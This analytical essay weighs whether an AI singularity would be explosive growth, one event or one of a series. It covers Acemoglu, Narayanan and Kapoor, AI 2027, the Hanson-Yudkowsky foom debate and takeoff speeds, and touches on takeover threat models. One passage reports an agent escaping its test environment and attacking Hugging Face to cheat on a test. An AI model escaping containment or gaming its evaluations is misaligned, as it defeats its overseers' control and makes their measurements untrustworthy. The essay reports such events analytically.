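Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Productivity growth wasn't accelerating, and although capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, the rise was so slow that any singularity would be many decades away. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin within about twenty years of his report, but not to rule it out later. That seems fair, because Nordhaus measured how well the computers of his time replaced workers. We can't infer much about a machine that can do an accountant's whole job from the fact that a spreadsheet can't.

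Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, estimated AI's effect on productivity directly in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI could affect about 20% of the work Americans do, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving about 14% of the cost of these tasks would raise productivity by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

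The arithmetic is sound, but small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot. If AI could affect half of all tasks, and firms automated 80% of those and saved 50% on each, the same multiplication would give 20% over the decade, or 1.8% a year. Acemoglu based his savings estimate on experiments with early chatbots and similar tools, and he left out scientific breakthroughs that AI might bring. His figure is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 could do for the economy in ten years, but it isn't evidence against Davidson, who was asking about machines that can replace workers altogether.

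### AI as a normal technology

Acemoglu's 23% implies that, for at least a decade, firms would not use AI for most of the work it could do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained why this might happen. The title is a little misleading, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They think AI will change society through the same slow steps, as a tool that people control rather than as a new species.

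"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the development of products that use it, and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. Invention can be very fast. In a few hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades, because mistakes on a real road can kill people and developers could extend their tests only gradually. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a machine can't simply read it. And some knowledge, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, requires experiments on people, which societies are right to limit.

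New technology spreads most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about fifty uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases doctors already suspected.

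"AI as Normal Technology" compares the adoption of AI with that of electricity, using work by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear. At first, factory owners who installed electric power saw little benefit. The gains came when they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more independence, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so each industry had to experiment.

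The comparison with electrification is better evidence that AI's effects will be slow than that they will be small. Electrified factories eventually transformed production, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that AI will do something similar. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and that machines might one day do every task that people do today. They expect people to move on to other work, much of it specifying what machines should do and checking that they do it. They also say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most of the limits on how quickly AI takes effect are outside the laboratory.

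In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will automate a large part of the economy all at once, and they doubt that "superintelligence", as usually described, is a coherent idea. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools, and that AI is one more tool. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Yet Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". That is only one step below the rise of humans on the scale of magnitude, so the change would be very large even under the best-known case for "normal" AI.

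### Replies and revisions

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The paper argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot today. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

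These figures show that general-purpose AI avoids some of the obstacles that stopped older tools, but not that it has changed medicine or law very much, since a doctor who asks it for a second opinion twice a month counts the same as one who has reorganised a clinic around it. Electric power was also widespread long before it made factories much more productive.

The reply is more convincing for self-driving cars. Human teenagers can learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. So developers needed two decades partly because machines learn badly from experience, which may improve. But faster learning would help much less with a drug trial, which takes years however clever the researchers are.

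AI Futures Project also thinks that diffusion through the whole economy matters less than use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, and if this leads to superintelligence, it could help remove the remaining obstacles. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges from a laboratory in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that research can advance only through repeated contact with real use. They answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a system can't overcome outside bottlenecks by improving its own design.

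Neither side has shown that it is right. A superintelligence could design a better factory, negotiate with regulators and write the training manual, all of which take people years. But it would still have to wait for concrete to set and patients to recover. How much time it would save depends on how much of the delay comes from people thinking and arguing rather than from physical processes, and nobody has measured this for the economy as a whole.

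Other critics dispute what the slowness proves. *AI is not normal technology* points out that a change can start gradually and still be unlike any earlier one. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. In the table, this corresponds to whether automation stops at 99% or reaches 100%, where a shortage of workers no longer limits output. This is the right question about the size of the change, but it doesn't settle when the change would happen.

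Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. In the 2025 guide, they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. In July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure, among other things, progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

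They also now treat bottlenecks as something people can change. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they ask whether computer simulations or different rules could speed up testing. This makes the theory more useful but less reassuring as a forecast of slow change, because a society that followed their advice would change faster.

### What had happened by late 2026

AI capabilities have advanced much faster than the economy has changed. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues wrote in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the announcement was hard to assess because Google hadn't released the code and the "single prompt" turned out to be many thousands of lines long. But they agreed that it added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little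 or no help.

Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. A quarter of American firms use it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Vinsel, a historian of technology, thinks people are taking up these tools in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

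Counting users makes the economic effect look larger than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If those hours were 25% more productive, labour productivity rose by about 0.1% to 0.9%. Even the bottom of that range is more than a year of the gains in Acemoglu's forecast, but a change of that size is very hard to distinguish from the economy's normal fluctuations.

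Growth figures show nothing unusual either. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson found in the spring of 2026 that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. The evidence on office workers has since become less clear. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to firms not hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI as only one possible cause.

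Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI capabilities. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored eighteen months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and the superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult math test, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

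This doesn't mean that those who forecast large economic effects have been right. Revenue of $100 billion is enormous for two young companies but is less than a thousandth of gross world product. Acemoglu's decade doesn't end until 2034, and Davidson didn't expect explosive growth this soon, so average growth in 2026 is consistent with both forecasts. It is evidence only against forecasts of an immediate boom.

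Effects on society may also be harder to predict than the technology. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast up to 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo has conceded that its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Others also misjudged AI's social effects. Many expected it to manipulate elections, and few expected so many users to form attachments to chatbots.

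The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for a milestone closer to the one Davidson needs: AI outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Todd's scores are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but he mostly scored predictions about tests and revenue, and the milestone requires success in every such occupation, including the hardest ones.

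### Whether output is the right measure

These estimates all measure the change by economic output, which can miss a great deal. In 1924 President Calvin Coolidge's sixteen-year-old son died of an infection that began with a tennis blister. A few dollars' worth of antibiotics would probably save him today, and the treatment would add only those few dollars to output. If AI found equally cheap cures for cancer, output might fall for a while as people stopped paying for expensive treatment. American households went from oil lamps and outdoor toilets to air conditioning and the internet with growth of only about 2% a year.

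Explosive growth could also leave daily life much as it was. Anton Korinek, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy that deals with it grows more slowly. If most of the new output were chips and power stations used to make more of both, people might not be much better off. O'Neill and colleagues argue that once people have met their needs, extra income does little for their wellbeing, while extra production still damages the environment.

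Slow adoption gives even less protection against harm than it does against change at work. Thompson accepted the economic half of the "normal technology" view but not its confidence about risk. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may need years to make good use of a model that a criminal can use against it the day it becomes available. Kapoor and Narayanan would address this by making society more resilient rather than by relying on slow diffusion.

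Yudkowsky described the most extreme case in a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano. He expected economic growth to stay fairly ordinary, perhaps 3% a year, until very shortly before a catastrophe. Laws and habits would keep AI out of housing, medicine and much else, so even impressive systems would add little to output. Long before anyone had rebuilt the economy around AI, some laboratory would build a system capable of acting against humanity.

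Christiano thinks people would have some warning, because companies would sell weaker systems before anyone could build such a powerful one, and those systems would already be speeding up economic growth. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss.

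AI companies sell every generation of models and earn a great deal from them, as Christiano expected. But economic growth has stayed average while machines have gone from school mathematics to helping Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, so capability can run a long way ahead of output. Ordinary growth figures are good evidence that the explosion Davidson describes hasn't begun, but very weak evidence about whether the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky describes is near, because he expects growth to look ordinary either way.

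## Whether it would be one event, several, or one already past

If machines can get far ahead of the economy, people may disagree about whether the Singularity has begun, as they did in July 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk, who helped found the company, wrote much the same on X. The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, doubted that the singularity had begun, because the models were still trying to finish a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. In his view, a singularity would also require AI that sets its own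 goals and can sustain itself.

Unlike the start of an earthquake, the start of the singularity is disputed. Even if the change is as large as Vinge expected, it may not be a sudden event. It might have a date, as the first atomic explosion did, or fill a short period, as a world war does. It might be the latest of several comparable breaks, after the rise of farming and industry. Or the great transformation might already have happened, with AI as a late addition to it. Some of these possibilities are compatible, since a short period can also be one of a series.

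### Hours or years

Vinge (2005) distinguished two kinds of "takeoff" in a conference talk. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may never agree on when it began or ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and has no obvious precursors. A hundred hours is about four days, which is hardly enough time for most people to learn what is happening or for a parliament to pass a law about it. Vinge thought a hard takeoff might happen as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race, and he compared its onset to an avalanche. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

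Only a hard takeoff would give the Singularity anything like a date. Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, objected to the word in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004). In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, as 1/*x* is at zero. He pointed out that history, by contrast, follows a continuous path. The creation of language changed everything, yet nobody can name the second when a language capable of Shakespeare arose. He suggested the image of a blind corner, a sharp turn that people can't see around until they get there. Brian Atkins replied under the post that Templeton was assuming a slow change, and that after a hard takeoff people could look back and name the 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed.

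Atkins had the better argument in this exchange, because a continuous change can still be an event. A building collapses continuously over several seconds, and we call the collapse an event because those seconds are so short compared with the years the building stood. A transition to smarter minds would be an event in the same sense if it were short compared with a human life, or with the time people need to respond.

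Developments since then count against a takeoff without precursors. AI companies have sold a long series of increasingly capable models, and researchers have measured how much these models speed up work on the next ones. Machines have also surpassed people in different skills at different times, such as arithmetic in the 1940s and chess in 1997, so it may never be clear when a machine first became smarter than a person.

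A threshold that machines can cross only once may have little immediate effect. The program Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov on 11 May 1997, and daily life continued as before. A more important threshold would be the point where machines could improve themselves without human help. They might cross it abruptly even after decades of warning signs.

### One leader or many

One reason to expect a single event is that one system might become far more capable than all the others and determine the outcome. The fullest argument over whether this would happen is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects posts from their shared blog, mostly from late 2008. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for very rapid self-improvement.

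Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build ever better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood all this years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without having become radically more productive. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He still holds this view, and says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most innovation consists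 of many little things.

Hanson also saw the gains from the biggest changes becoming less concentrated over time. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the gains from farming and industry were shared far more widely. He thought this was mainly because information had come to spread more easily. People copy what works, and shared standards make copying easier.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because better tools did too little to improve the minds designing them, whereas an AI could rewrite its own mind. He also expected its improvements to stay local, because two AIs with different designs would each store what they learned about an apple, say, in a form the other couldn't read. Each would then find it easier to learn alone than to trade. An AI could also expand in ways no animal can. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, but a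 successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Hanson answered that twenty deep insights that each double a system's power would multiply it by about a million. But the world has roughly ten billion people's worth of ability, so a system that started level with one person would need about 33 doublings to match everyone else. Yudkowsky denied that minds add up like this, since four chimpanzees don't equal one human, even though their brains together are about as large. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

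Yudkowsky said his case would hold even if takeoff took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that the world might then have a year to notice the machine and destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but not unprecedented.

There would be a single winner only if the leader grew a great deal in the time its rivals needed to catch up. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be if its rivals followed the same path later.

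| Capability doubles every | Advantage if rivals are two weeks behind | Advantage if rivals are six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |
| Month | 1.4 times | 64 times |
| Week | 4 times | 67 million times |

A six-month lead means little at the slow growth rates at the top of the table but is decisive at the fast rates at the bottom. Leaks would matter as much as speed. If capability doubles every week but a rival can copy everything within two weeks, the rival is at most a factor of four behind.

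Both men were partly right about what has happened since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models of broadly similar ability, and new methods tend to spread between companies, as Hanson expected. But Hanson also called it pure fantasy that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, and engineers built language models in much that way. (In his defence, the data was human writing, and he did think AI would have to inherit a great deal of what people already know.)

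Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his analysis ruled out. In one, programmers push a system to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. The models of 2026 look much like that in mathematics and programming, though he could answer that they haven't yet reached that level at everything.

The singularity could also be a single event without a single winner. Hanson thought the next growth mode might take over within several years. Even if a thousand firms shared the gains, that would still be one short period of very large change. Yudkowsky noted that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with each other than that people will keep up with AIs. It would be stronger evidence against a single short period if machines took over nearly all AI research and progress only doubled in speed and stayed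 there.

### The next in a series

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson calls the switches to farming and industry singularities, which would make the next one at least the third. He observes that each switch took much less time than the previous economy had taken to double. The world economy now doubles about every two decades, so if the pattern holds, the next switch would take well under twenty years.

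Yudkowsky's list is shorter. He thought that farming set "too low a standard", and that the world had shattered only twice before, with the first molecule that copied itself and with human intelligence. So he too expected a third break. These earlier breaks make it awkward to call the next one "the" Singularity. Templeton drew that conclusion in a later comment on his own post, writing that there have been a few singularities already and may be more. He would speak only of the next singularity, without a capital letter.

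Chaisson, who sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones in cosmic history, bases his view on measurements. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012), he gauges complexity by how much energy flows through each gram of a system every second. Here are some of his figures, converted into watts per kilogram:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Milky Way today | 0.00001 |
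| The Sun, from young star to old red giant | 0.0001 to 0.012 |
| Plants and animals | 0.1 to 10 |
| Human society, from early farmers to today | 10 to about 300 |
| Machines, from early industry to jet aircraft | 10 to about 3,000 |

Chaisson uses "singularity" for any major milestone in this long rise, but the figures don't show that the steps are equally significant. A jet aircraft scores about ten times as high as the society that designed it, so the measure must leave out much of what makes a society important. The measure also doesn't identify any breaks in the rise, so someone has to decide beforehand which steps count as singularities.

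If the change belongs to a series, another break of similar size should follow some day. Extinction would refute that, as would a limit on intelligence that left nothing comparable to discover, but it might take a very long time to find out. For now, the main weakness of this view is that nobody agrees on which earlier breaks belong in the series.

### Whether anyone would notice

In June 2025, a year before announcing that the moment had arrived, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had already started and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". As an example, he says people are amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. In his account, progress always looks vertical to those looking ahead and flat to those looking back, but it is one smooth curve. He expects people in the 2030s will still love their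 families and swim in lakes.

Parts of Altman's account are hard to reconcile. A smooth exponential curve has no point that marks the start of a takeoff. He also imagines machines doing a decade of research in a month, which is 120 times the old pace and would appear as a sharp bend in the curve.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families and swam in lakes, so the 2030s could fit Altman's description and still be almost unrecognisable. He thinks exponential growth naturally starts calmly. He also doubts Altman's belief that people can adapt to almost anything, because people can't adapt to something that kills them or learn to compete with a rival that is better at everything.

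Still, the Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for a vast change that most people don't notice. By the usual dating, it was under way by 1800. The economist Robert Gordon cites an estimate that the western economy grew by only 0.06% a year between the years 1 and 1820, which adds up to 3% in half a century. Growth had picked up a little by 1800, but Gordon writes in *The end of economic growth* (2016) that even a child born in 1820 entered an almost medieval world. People lit their homes with candles, treated illness with folk remedies and travelled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship could take them. The phrase "Industrial Revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, after the historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on it.

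Some people experienced the Industrial Revolution as an event. English textile workers began smashing machines in 1811 because the machines threatened their wages, while a farmer a hundred miles away might have seen nothing unusual. A change can therefore be enormous without most people feeling it as an event, if it starts in a few trades and takes several generations to reach everybody else.

This kind of calm is incompatible with the speed Altman predicts. The farmer of 1800 felt little because little changed around him in any one year, whereas Altman expects that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. If AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, most people may find the change manageable, but the advances he predicts will take much longer to arrive.

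### Whether it has already happened

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the Singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution and says it had ended by the close of 1918. In his account, that period had every feature people expect of a Singularity. Technology grew exponentially and nobody could predict where it would lead. Human life changed in profoundly disorienting ways, and the old limits of space and time gave way. Markets and bureaucracies, which he counts as vast inhuman systems for processing information, appeared and drew in more and more of the world. The economic historian Brad DeLong adopts the idea but divides the history into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010, which puts the end almost a century later than Shalizi does.

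The philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes a similar case from his own family in *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008). His grandmother lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over those years, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, says he has seen mainly the information age and the contraceptive pill, along with a Moon landing that led to little. Readers answered with long lists of their own, including body scanners, satellite navigation and container shipping, so the result depends on who draws up the list, as it does with the milestone charts.

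Gordon's evidence is firmer because it is quantitative. No American household had electric wiring in 1880. By 1940, almost every urban home had it, 94% had water and sewer pipes, and more than half had a refrigerator. Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 in roughly a century. Output per hour of work grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, by 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and by 1.7% after that. An hour's work therefore produced nearly ten times as much in 1970 as in 1870.

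Gordon considers that century unrepeatable, since many of its achievements could happen only once. Running water, for example, could free a family from carrying pails only once. Much of what came later also depends on the earlier inventions. When Hurricane Sandy cut off power in parts of New York in 2012, people lost their lifts, heating and refrigerators, and their phones and laptops stopped working once the batteries ran down.

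He makes a strong case that daily life in America changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. But every great improvement can happen only once, and that doesn't rule out different ones later. Someone in 1870 could have pointed out that the railway had freed travellers from the speed of a horse and that this could never happen again, yet the aeroplane was still to come.

Shalizi's checklist also leaves out Vinge's main condition, that minds better than human ones take over the work of invention. A market may process more information than any person can, but people still designed the steam engines. If machines do take over invention, it will be hard to describe that as part of a singularity that ended in 1918.

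AI would have to produce changes comparable to those Gordon measured to show that the biggest change is not behind us. For example, output per hour could grow faster than 2.8% a year for several decades, or life expectancy could rise by another 27 years. Neither has happened yet, so the claim that the biggest change is behind us still holds for daily life, though not for the source of inventions.

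### The same change at two speeds

Suppose world output grows a hundredfold, either over two hundred years or over five. The slow case means growth of 2.3% a year, doubling every thirty years, while the fast case means 151% a year, doubling every nine months. The slow case is roughly what happened between 1820 and 2019, when world output grew about a hundredfold, going by Maddison's estimate for 1820 and Roodman's figure for 2019.

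The table compares the two cases on the five claims that people make when they call the Singularity a discontinuity.

| Claim | Over 5 years | Over 200 years | Does it depend on speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A hundredfold | A hundredfold | No |
| Speed | Doubles every nine months | Doubles every thirty years | Yes, by definition |
| Unpredictability | Almost no time to correct a wrong forecast | Each generation can correct the last one's forecasts | Partly |
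| Irreversibility | The last chance to turn back may pass before anyone notices | People have time to turn back, if they want to | Partly |
| Uniqueness | Little time for rivals to catch up or for separate changes to unfold | Plenty of time for both | Largely |

People can't foresee the outcome of a large change even when it comes slowly. Nobody in 1820, for example, could have described the internet. But a fast change also deprives people of the chance to revise their expectations along the way. A slow change can still become irreversible, as electrification did, but it gives people more opportunity to stop before then.

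Whether the singularity would be a single event depends most on its speed. The growth since 1820 includes steam power, electricity and computers, which arrived decades apart, and countries that started late, such as Japan, had time to catch up. Historians have several names for the changes of this period, but they would probably need only one if everything had happened in five years. Speed wouldn't make the singularity the last change of its kind, though, because another could always follow.
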